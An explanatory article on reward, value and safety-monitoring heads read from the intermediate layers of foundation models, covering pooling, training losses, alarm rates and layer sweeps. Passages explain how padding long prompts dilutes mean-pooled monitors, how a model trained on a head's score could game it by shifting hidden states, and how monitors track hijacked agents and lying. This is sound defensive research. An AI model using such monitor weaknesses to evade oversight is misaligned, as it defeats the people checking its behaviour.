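# Reward and monitoring heads on the intermediate layers of foundation models

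## How a head reads a layer

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Chatbots, image generators, video generators and a growing number of robots run on foundation models. Most of these models are transformers, which are stacks of similar processing steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of vectors and outputs a changed list. A head is a small extra network that turns the vectors from one of these layers into a score. The score might estimate the probability that a prompt asks for help with a weapon, how good a finished answer is, or how well a half-finished robot movement will turn out. Since the model computes the vectors anyway, a simple head adds very little computation.

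A monitoring head flags or blocks inputs, outputs or actions. A reward head rates a finished response, image or video, while a value head (or critic) predicts the reward still to come for an unfinished one. The foundation model underneath is called the backbone. Researchers usually call a head a probe if it detects a single property and the backbone's weights stay fixed while the head trains.

### From tokens to next-token scores

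Suppose a user types "quick bomb recipe" into a chatbot. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here, say, one per word), and replaces each token with a vector of fixed length. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) puts that length at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer in turn then adds to these vectors through two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens by computing, for each token, a weighted mix of what the other tokens' vectors contain and adding it to that token's vector. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately and adds the result to that vector. After layer 20, the vector for "bomb" is its original vector plus everything the first 20 layers added. This running total is the token's hidden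 state at layer 20. Elhage and colleagues point out that information one layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns each hidden state into a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The scores at the final position determine which token the model is likely to produce next.

In most language models, attention runs only backwards, so a token's hidden state can contain information only from that token and earlier ones. At any layer, only the hidden state for "recipe", the last of the three tokens, can reflect the whole prompt. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) therefore treats the last token's vector as a possible summary of everything before it. Transformers that generate images work in much the same way, with image patches in place of words.

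Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so the same head design fits any layer. But the information they encode changes with depth, and only the last layer's vectors feed directly into the next-token scores.

### The score

A simple head computes

s = σ(w · f(h) + b)

Here h stands for the hidden states at the chosen layer, one vector h_t for each token t. The pooling rule f reduces them to a single vector. The head multiplies each number in that vector by the matching learned weight in w, sums the products and adds a learned constant b. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) uses essentially this formula to detect requests for help with biological weapons.

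Pooling can determine whether a monitor works. For example, suppose each hidden state in the earlier three-token prompt has two numbers, and the head has w = (1, −1) and b = −1.

| Token | Hidden state | w · h_t |
|---|---|---|
| quick | (0, 2) | −2 |
| bomb | (5, 1) | 4 |
| recipe | (1, 3) | −2 |

Mean pooling averages the three vectors, which gives (2, 2). The weighted sum is 2 − 2 = 0, adding b gives −1, and σ(−1) is about 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the prompt passes. Maximum pooling keeps only the highest token score, the 4 from "bomb". Adding b gives 3, σ(3) is about 0.95, and the head flags the prompt. Adding 97 harmless tokens that each score −2 lowers the mean-pooled output to 0.05 but leaves the max-pooled output at 0.95.

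(There are two conventions for the maximum. The calculation above scores every token and then takes the highest score. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, instead take the maximum of each coordinate and score the resulting vector. In the example that vector is (5, 3), which belongs to none of the three tokens, and the score is 0.73. For the mean and a linear head the order makes no difference.)

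Real monitors show the same dilution. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained heads on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on attacks inside very long prompts full of code. A linear head with mean pooling missed 99.13% of these attacks. To remedy this dilution, Cunningham and colleagues had proposed smoothing the token scores with a moving average and taking the highest smoothed value. That rule missed only 1.73% of the attacks in the Gemini tests.

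Taking the maximum also has a weakness, because every extra token is another chance for a harmless prompt to produce one high score. The moving-average rule flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts, against 0.5% for the mean, and one head that added up 20 separate maxima flagged 82.14%. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts.

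Maximum pooling is the wrong rule for some properties. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained heads to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage. Rules that used every token did best, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context. Last-token reading did consistently poorly there, but it beat maximum pooling in every comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which covered truthfulness and sentiment. Because no pooling rule is best in every case, a comparison between layers is not very informative unless each layer uses the same rule.

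### Linear, multilayer and attention heads

Apart from the final sigmoid, the head in the example is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds. Its weights w define one direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far a hidden state lies along that direction. Such a head takes little compute and is hard to overfit, but it can only detect a property that the layer already encodes along some direction.

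A multilayer head applies one or more nonlinear steps before the final sum, so it can respond to combinations of features, such as one being present without another. More steps do not always help. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reward heads on a model that handles images and text. On one benchmark of preference judgements, accuracy rose from 71.2% with a linear head to 76.5% with a two-layer head, then fell to 71.4% with three layers.

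An attention head in this sense, which is separate from the attention inside the transformer, learns how to pool the tokens. It has two weight vectors. The first, q, gives each token a weight proportional to e^(q · h_t), and the second, v, scores the token. With q = (1, 0) and v equal to the earlier w, "bomb" receives 98% of the weight in the example and the prompt scores 0.95. But the weights must add up to one, so appending a thousand tokens like "quick" lowers the score to 0.10. This is probably why the plain attention head in the Gemini tests missed 87.88% of the long-prompt attacks when trained only on short prompts.

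### What the head learns to predict

Monitoring, reward and value heads can be identical in structure. They differ in the loss, the number that training tries to make small.

For a monitoring head, each training example has a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]. If "quick bomb recipe" has the label 1, the mean-pooled score of 0.27 gives a loss of 1.31, and the maximum-pooled score of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05. Training adjusts w and b to lower the average loss.

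People find it hard to give an answer an absolute grade and easier to say which of two answers they prefer, so reward heads usually learn from pairs. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. Write each strength as e^r, where r is the head's output without the sigmoid, and the probability becomes σ(r_A − r_B). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the human choice:

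−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

In the default design that Lambert describes, the reward head is linear and takes the last layer's hidden state at the last token. If the head gives the preferred response a reward of 2 and the rejected response a reward of 1, the probability that the first is preferred is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same results, because only the difference counts. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, whereas a monitoring score can be trained to estimate a probability.

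A value head produces a number at every token, and its usual loss is the squared difference between that number and the reward the model went on to collect. For language models the reward often comes only once the answer is complete, so every token in one answer has the same target. The correct prediction can still differ between tokens, as *TPPO* (2026) points out. Suppose a model writes ten solutions that all begin with the same line, and six end in the right answer and earn a reward of 1, while the other four earn 0. At that line the head has six targets of 1 and four of 0, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.6, the average reward from that point on. *Start Classifying* (2026) proposes replacing this regression with classification, but regression remains typical.

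A value head's targets also change during training, because it predicts what the current model will achieve, and that model is still being trained. A reward head can instead learn from a fixed collection of comparisons.

### Measuring a monitor

The most common measure of a monitoring head's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

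AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing layers, but a deployed monitor needs one. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is closer to what an operator needs to know. To measure it, an evaluator sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of harmless cases are wrongly flagged, then counts the share of harmful cases that score above it. McKenzie and colleagues' attention head had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate.

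At those rates, if a service received a million prompts, 100 of them harmful, the monitor would catch 43 of the harmful prompts. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, more than 230 for every harmful prompt it caught. Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of real traffic, and under that assumption harmless prompts produce nearly all the alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured the effect for detectors that analyse logs of an agent's tool calls rather than hidden states. With attacks in 2% of sessions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

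A head with a good AUROC can even have a recall of zero. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a head that used an AI agent's averaged hidden states to predict whether the agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in its data. The head's AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum for a reliable estimate, so the exact zero is somewhat uncertain. False alarms also accumulate when a head scores the same task repeatedly. If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, ten readings wrongly flag 40% of harmless tasks.

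Low false positive rates take a lot of data to establish. By Gao's formula, setting a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, and a 1% limit takes at least 299. Cunningham and colleagues found recall at a single low false positive rate too noisy, so they used a variant of AUROC restricted to rates between 0.1% and 10%.

### Probing layer by layer

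The practice of fitting a linear head to each layer goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear probe at each depth of image classifiers to predict the image's class. They blocked the probes' training signal from reaching the network, an operation now known as stop-gradient or detaching, so that training the probes would not change the network. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block.

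The class becomes easier to extract with a weighted sum at deeper layers, even though each layer computes its output from the layer before and so cannot contain more information about the image. These networks were also trained on the same classes that the probes predicted. A property that the network never had to output, such as whether a prompt is dangerous, may not become easier to extract with depth. Researchers usually check this with a layer sweep, training the same head at every candidate layer and comparing the results on fresh data.

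Anyone who attaches a head to a foundation model makes three choices, and most disagreements about where heads belong stem from them. The first is the readout layer, the layer whose hidden states the head receives. The second is whether to freeze the backbone. A head on a frozen backbone can use only what the layer already encodes. If the backbone isn't frozen, training the head also changes the readout layer and the layers below it, but not those above. The third is whether to use the head's score only to monitor the model or also to train it. A model trained on the score can raise it by behaving better or by changing the hidden states the head reads.

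## What different layers encode

The default reward head that Lambert describes takes the last layer's hidden states as input. These states have been through the most computation, but a language model uses them only to compute next-token scores. Hidden states in the middle layers can also influence later tokens through attention.

Suppose one user asks how to make bread and another how to make a bomb, and the model is about to begin both answers with "To". At the last layer, the difference between the requests no longer helps to choose that word. The rest of each answer depends on the difference, but the model can get it from intermediate layers, so training puts little pressure on the last layer to keep the difference easy to read. The same argument applies to image generators that start from random noise and remove some of it at each step. Their last layer estimates the noise to remove,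 which depends only indirectly on whether the picture is obscene.

But a layer may still keep information it does not need. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had given a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes could still detect speech sounds in the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, although those sounds accounted for a negligible share of what the hidden states encoded. The specialisation argument is therefore mostly about how easily a simple head can extract a property, which has to be measured.

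### Middle layers of language models

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used the hidden states from every layer as embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text. They tested these on 32 English tasks from a standard benchmark. Ten were classification tasks, such as recognising toxic comments or working out what a bank customer wants. The rest involved comparing the meanings of two sentences (nine tasks), grouping texts by subject (six), ranking candidate texts by relevance (four) and judging whether two texts matched (three).

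The models in the study differed in design. Pythia, Llama 3 and Mamba all predict the next token, but Pythia and Llama 3 are transformers, while Mamba carries a running state forward instead of using attention. BERT, an older transformer, fills in masked words using the context on both sides. The study also included LLM2Vec, a set of Llama 3 models modified to use context on both sides as well.

On nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the final layer. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

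Those figures compare the best of many layers with one fixed layer, which favours the intermediate layers, since a few of them would beat the last by luck. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, report what happens at a single depth. They tested nine newer language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 24 multilingual classification tasks. Hidden states from 60% of the way up the stack scored between 1.1 points worse and 1.3 points better than those from the last layer. The average gain was about half a point. (Even this depth had some advantage, because the researchers chose it after seeing which depths did best.)

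They gained more by reading each token's vector after it is normalised (rescaled to roughly a standard length) and before it enters the MLP. At 60% depth, these normalised vectors beat the last layer's hidden states by 2.0 to 3.5 points. This may be because raw hidden states vary in length, so a few long ones can dominate an average over tokens. A layer sweep over raw hidden states would have missed most of the available gain.

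### The compression valley

To explain why middle layers do well, Skean and colleagues compared layers on seven measures of representation quality. The central one is matrix-based entropy, which measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. Put the hidden states of a prompt's tokens into the rows of a matrix Z and find the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which give the amount of variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares p_i. The entropy is then

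S = −Σ p_i log p_i

For the three tokens of "quick bomb recipe" in the earlier example, the nonzero eigenvalues are 30 and 10. Their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.56. An even split would give 0.69, and vectors that all lay on one line would give 0.

Dataset entropy and effective rank are closely related to this measure. Curvature measures how sharply the path turns from one token's vector to the next. The remaining three (InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME) test whether two misspelt copies of a text get similar vectors. Across the layers of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, all seven were strongly related to the task scores, especially DiME, curvature and InfoNCE.

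In Pythia, the entropy within a prompt drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers, a dip researchers call the compression valley. Skean and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the middle layers discard noise while keeping what matters.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, give a more mechanical explanation. In the middle layers, the first token (usually a marker for the start of the text) gets a hidden state that can be thousands of times longer than those of the other tokens. One such vector is enough to produce the valley. Adding a token with the hidden state (1000, 0) to the three-token example cuts the entropy from 0.56 to about 0.0002, even though the vectors for "quick", "bomb" and "recipe" don't change.

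The researchers confirmed the cause by stopping the first layer's MLP in Llama 3 8B from writing to the first token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This also ended the attention sink, in which attention in the middle layers tends to concentrate on the first token and so limits how much information moves between the other tokens.

Low entropy in the middle layers is weak evidence that they have filtered the text, because it can come from one token that has nothing to do with the content. For the same reason, heads that average over tokens at these depths should probably leave out the first token, as Odonnat and colleagues did with all special markers.

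### The effect of the training objective

Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of its input from the pieces before it. Their best evidence comes from five vision transformers, where they used probes to predict an image's class from each layer. ViT learned from labelled images, BEiT and MAE learned by filling in hidden patches, and DINOv2 learned to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image. In these four models, accuracy rose up to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, was trained autoregressively on image patches. It had an entropy valley, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. All five models process images, so the type of data can't explain the difference.

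Autoregression can't be the whole explanation either. Mamba is autoregressive, yet its entropy changes much less with depth than Pythia's. ModernBERT, which fills in masked words, has a last layer that works poorly for some tasks. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, used the model to classify requests to a digital assistant by topic. A probe on the last layer was right 78.1% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a probe on four layers chosen by their selection method and 93.9% for one on four layers chosen at random. Most of the improvement therefore came from not relying on the last layer alone.

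*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a better account. The researchers trained a 50-layer vision model at Meta to match images with their captions, a non-autoregressive objective. They then attached a language model to one of three layers, continued training, and tested the combination on several kinds of task.

| Readout layer | Questions about text in images | Captioning | Other image questions | Video questions |
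|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |

The vision model's last layer is best at captioning, the task most like matching images with captions. On questions that require reading text in an image, it scores more than nine points below layer 47, averaged over several benchmarks. When the vision model was kept frozen, the last layer did very badly at locating the object that a phrase describes.

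Bolya and colleagues conclude that the last few layers work as a decoder, turning general features into the single summary vector that the training objective compares with a caption. In a 24-layer version of the model, this decoder took up about six layers. Making the model larger improved object detection from its best layer but not from its last layer.

On this account, the last layer suits tasks close to the training objective and is less useful for tasks further from it. The four vision models whose accuracy rose through the last layer fit this account reasonably well, since ViT learned from labels to recognise the main object in a photograph, and DINOv2 learned something similar. On other tasks, such as answering questions about an image, Bolya and colleagues found that DINOv2 also performs best before the last layer.

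Odonnat and colleagues found a related pattern in 15 vision models and 18 image datasets. The best place to attach a probe was most often still inside the last layer, but the gain from searching elsewhere was larger on datasets where the default probe did badly (the rank correlation was 0.87). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a probe that is already right 99% of the time has little room to improve. In a more informative controlled test, they trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted copies. The best depth moved earlier as the corruption got worse. If that held for monitoring heads, an earlier layer would be a safer choice under distribution shift, though corrupted photographs are very different from unusual jailbreaks.

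Further training can also change which layers hold the most useful features. After Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned a vision model on the target data, probe accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers. Similarly, Bolya and colleagues discarded their model's last three layers and trained the rest together with a language model. The new last layer then performed best in every category, including locating objects, for which the training data had no examples. In *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), six of the seven video and multimodal models had an intermediate layer that beat the last on some task, but the two models trained to produce embeddings did best at or near the last layer.

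For safety questions, a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests is probably an intermediate case. The first word of its reply depends on whether it will refuse, so its last layer has to encode that decision, but not necessarily the reason for it.

### Why very early layers are a poor choice

Earlier layers are not always better. Before the first layer, the vector for "bomb" is the same in "bath bomb recipe" and "pipe bomb recipe", so a head with maximum pooling there could do little more than match keywords. Attention first has to copy information about "bath" or "pipe" into the vector for "bomb", and later layers have to combine the two into something like "cosmetic" or "weapon". Properties such as deception or the quality of an argument presumably take even more steps.

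*Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) summarises earlier work, which usually found that lower layers encode mainly the words themselves, middle layers encode grammar and upper layers encode meaning. Factual knowledge is easier to read from intermediate layers than from the last. A layer's usefulness therefore tends to rise with depth and then fall. Odonnat and colleagues tested nine language models and found that the normalised vectors were most useful at about 70% depth in the Qwen3 models and about 50% in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

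The best layers can be far from the middle when the property is concrete. Batra and colleagues tested a speech model, Wav2Vec 2.0, on two tasks. For detecting faked speech, their method combined layers 0 to 3, which raised accuracy from 90.9% with the last layer alone to 98.8%. For recognising emotion, it combined layers 5 to 8, which raised accuracy from 37.8% to 69.1%. Faked speech leaves small acoustic traces in the raw sound, so deeper layers have nothing to add and may lose them. Emotion depends on patterns over a longer stretch of speech.

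A depth that worked for one property is only a starting guess for another, so researchers who build heads for harm detection or reward usually run their own layer sweeps.

### Has the head learned the right property?

A head that does well in a layer sweep may not have learned the property the labels are meant to represent. If every harmful prompt in the training data mentions a weapon and no harmless prompt does, a head that detects weapon words will get a perfect score. Early layers will also look good in the sweep, because individual words are easiest to read there.

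In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe can score well by memorising a label for each word. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, to label each word with its part of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a fixed label chosen at random, so "cat" might always have label 17. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the probe's part-of-speech accuracy minus its control-task accuracy its selectivity.

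A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task that measures memorisation. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer improved tagging by only 0.1 points but made the probe far better at memorising, which is a good reason to use linear heads when the aim is to learn what the model's layers encode.

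Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. On parts of speech, the linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The probe may have scored higher on the first layer only because it could identify words more easily there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unnaturally simple and rewarding pure memorisation, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same control label. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks are unsuitable where words have no fixed labels to memorise. This is roughly true of many monitors, because they label whole prompts and most prompts occur only once. A more direct check for these monitors is to test them on examples that separate the property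 from its likely correlates, such as harmless recipes for bath bombs and dangerous requests that never name a weapon.

### Does the model use what the head reads?

Even if a head has learned the right property, the model may not use that information at that layer, or at all. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a model always chooses the first option, even though the score it computes for the second option reveals the right answer every time. A probe would be perfectly accurate, but the model would still be wrong whenever the first option was wrong.

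Finding out whether a model uses some information requires an intervention. The approach in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) is to remove a property from the hidden states, let the model continue from the altered states, and see whether its output changes. If the head reads a single direction w, the removal is

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Removing w = (1, −1) changes the vector for "bomb" from (5, 1) to (3, 3), and its weighted sum drops from 4 to 0. For comparison, the experimenter also removes random directions. If removing w affects the model no more than removing a random direction does, the model probably wasn't using the information the head reads, although it might have a second copy along another direction.

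*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tested whether small models trained on sequences of balanced brackets use the information that probes can decode from them. Probes could decode how deeply each bracket was nested, even on unfamiliar kinds of sequence. Removing the directions the probes found made almost no difference to the models' behaviour.

The layer where a property is easiest to read can also differ from the layer where it matters most to the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects by replacing some hidden states with those from another input. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the objects' hidden states, but replacing those states left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about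 the count there. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B was at its ceiling at every layer, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5, so comparing probe accuracy across layers could not have identified that layer.

A head that reliably detects requests for bomb recipes is a useful monitor even if the model itself doesn't use the information the head relies on. Whether the model uses that information matters more when the head is supposed to detect something about the model's own behaviour, such as lying.

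In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a head that reads truthfulness from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then split its hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the head's weights, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer.

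Removing features from this overlap flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing 16 features that only the head relied on flipped 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random features. But removing the head-only features shifted the head's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones. A change to the hidden states can therefore shift a truth monitor's score substantially while leaving most of the model's answers unchanged.

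## Which layers serve safety classifiers best

In published layer sweeps, heads that detect harm usually do best when attached about 40% to 70% of the way through the model's layers. But heads on the last layer, or the deepest one tested, typically score only one or two points lower. Gaps that small can easily arise by chance, and they often matter less than which tokens the head reads and which datasets it is trained on.

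### Published layer sweeps

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, trained heads to judge agent trajectories, the records of what a language model does when it works with tools such as email or payment systems. A separate model, Qwen3-4B, processes the whole record, and the head reads that model's hidden states. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful), and macro-F1 averages the F1 of the harmful and harmless classes. The heads' macro-F1 rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36, and fell to 79.0 at the last layer.

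*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested heads on six layers in each of several Llama models. The heads detected harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a large collection that includes many prompts written to get around safety training.

In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that monitors a response while the model writes it and edits hidden states that look harmful. They used linear probes on the last token of finished responses to choose a layer for the system. They excluded the last four layers because the system also needs a second layer, four layers above the first.

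In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared the final layer with the best single layer in nine chat models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used the last token of the prompt and picked the best layer using data held back from training.

| Study | Model | Task and measure | Best layer | Best score | Final-layer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and Anderson | Qwen3-4B | Agent trajectories, macro-F1 | 22 of 36 (61%) | 80.9 | 79.0 |
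| Oldfield and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful prompts, F1 | 12 of 28 (43%) | 95.52 | 94.23 at layer 24, the deepest tested |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful prompts, F1 | 12 of 32 (38%) | 96.35 | 94.91 at layer 30, the deepest tested |
| Garg and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Harmful responses, accuracy | 20 of 36 (56%) | 83.4 | Not tested |
| Garg and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful responses, accuracy | 14 of 32 (44%) | 84.0 | Not tested |
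| Garg and colleagues | InternLM3-8B | Harmful responses, accuracy | 34 of 48 (71%) | 86.2 | Not tested |
| Sim and Park | Average of nine models | Harmful prompts, AUROC × 100 | Chosen for each model | 94.1 | 93.3 |

The measures differ, so scores are comparable only within a row. All the heads in the table are linear. Sim and Park's figures come from test data, while the others come from the validation data that the researchers used to compare layers.

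Where a late layer has a score, the gap is between 0.8 and 1.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the test score of Jiao and Anderson's chosen probe is ±1.9 points. The gap is probably less uncertain, because the validation set was about four times larger and all layers were evaluated on the same trajectories. Garg and colleagues repeated their sweep for Qwen and Llama with longer responses and three random seeds. The layers they had chosen were within 0.25 points of the best, so several layers must have been about equally good.

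Other choices made a bigger difference than the layer. Oldfield and colleagues also tested a head that adds products of hidden-state coordinates to the usual weighted sum. On validation data from Llama-3.2-3B, this head scored 96.63 at layer 24, above the best score of a linear head at any layer. But on the test set, its advantage at layer 12 shrank to 0.16 points (84.78 against 84.62). Both heads scored more than ten points lower on the test set than on the validation data, a drop several times the difference between any two layers.

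Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, studying requests for help with biological weapons, found that the quality of linear probes remained high through the final layer. This conflicts with the table less than it may seem, since a final layer that scores one point below the best could also count as high.

### Why the last layer sometimes does as well

The most likely explanation is the task. Jiao and Anderson distinguished harm that is explicit in the text from harm that depends on how an agent uses a tool. For the second kind, they used 180 pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions. In the unsafe copy, the description of the tool the agent called was missing information. In one pair, a login tool's inputs were named "username" and "password" in the safe copy but "u" and "p" in the unsafe one, so the description no longer showed which input was for the password.

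The researchers gave these pairs to three guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. The guards' outputs ranked the unsafe copy higher no more often than chance. But a single direction in their hidden states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When the researchers instead damaged the description of a tool that the agent never called, accuracy in Qwen3-4B was 54%, so the direction wasn't just detecting damaged descriptions. The signal was strongest in intermediate layers and weakened towards the last layer.

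The guards' outputs did much better on explicit harm, ranking more than 70% of pairs correctly. A request for help with a biological weapon is closer to explicit harm, and the last layer of a chatbot trained to refuse such requests has to encode the decision to refuse.

Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence that the output task matters. Jiao and Anderson trained their two backbones to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and then searched again for the best layer. The best layer moved from layer 22 to layer 33 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, and from layer 16 to the last of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary refusal training may have a similar but weaker effect.

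Probe accuracy also depends on token position. Before each reply, a chat model receives a few fixed tokens that mark the start of its turn. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, inserted these tokens partway through a response and trained probes on their hidden states. The probes were more than 99.5% accurate on validation data and beat probes on the last response token at every layer, probably because refusal training teaches the model to decide at the start-of-turn tokens whether to refuse. A layer sweep that probes only the last response token could therefore find the best layer for that token but miss a much better readout at another position.

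Pooling could also matter, because the next word changes from token to token while the harmfulness of a request mostly doesn't. Averaging over tokens should therefore cancel some of the next-word information in the last layer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Oldfield and colleagues averaged over tokens and still saw scores fall by 1.3 to 1.4 points in the late layers.

In Sim and Park's results, the advantage of the best single layer over the final one depended little on model size and more on model family. It was 1.4 to 1.5 points in all three Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), 0 to 0.5 points in the Llama models (1 billion to 70 billion), and 0.3 to 0.5 points in the Qwen3 models. The families differ perhaps because each developer trains its models differently.

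Wrong labels can also hide a real gap. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a head with true accuracy a will appear to have accuracy

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

and the gap between two layers shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 10% of the labels wrong, layers with true accuracies of 95% and 92% would score 86.0% and 83.6%.

Real labelling errors aren't random. Harder data also doesn't always narrow the gap between layers. On three benchmarks with less obvious prompts, Sim and Park found that the gap grew to between 2.1 and 2.9 points for the Gemma models. For the two smaller Llama models it reversed, with the final layer ahead by 0.4 and 1.3 points, but differences of that size are within the variation between random seeds.

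### How choosing a layer inflates its score

Suppose a model has 36 layers and a head on any of them would be right exactly 80% of the time. A researcher tests a head at each layer on 500 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 36 scores would on average be 2.12 standard errors above the truth. The researcher would report a best layer with 83.8% accuracy and, on average, a last layer with 80%, even though the layers are equally good.

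In practice the errors aren't independent, because the heads all use the same examples and neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. If the correlation between any two layers' errors is 0.9, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9) and falls to 1.2 points, which is still about the size of the gaps in the table. With 2,000 examples, the inflation would be 0.6 points.

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, write that earlier work on single layers typically picked the layer that scored best on the whole test set. They instead chose theirs on 100 separate examples, so the choice did not bias the test score. They could still have missed the best layer, because even an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of three points when measured on 100 examples. But a wrong choice lowers accuracy only slightly when many layers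 perform almost equally well.

In the Llama-3.1-8B sweep in *Beyond Linear Probes*, the linear head did best at layer 12 on validation data. On test data, it did best at layer 10, scoring 85.23 compared with 84.84 at layer 12. Choosing the layer by its test score would have inflated the reported result by 0.39 points.

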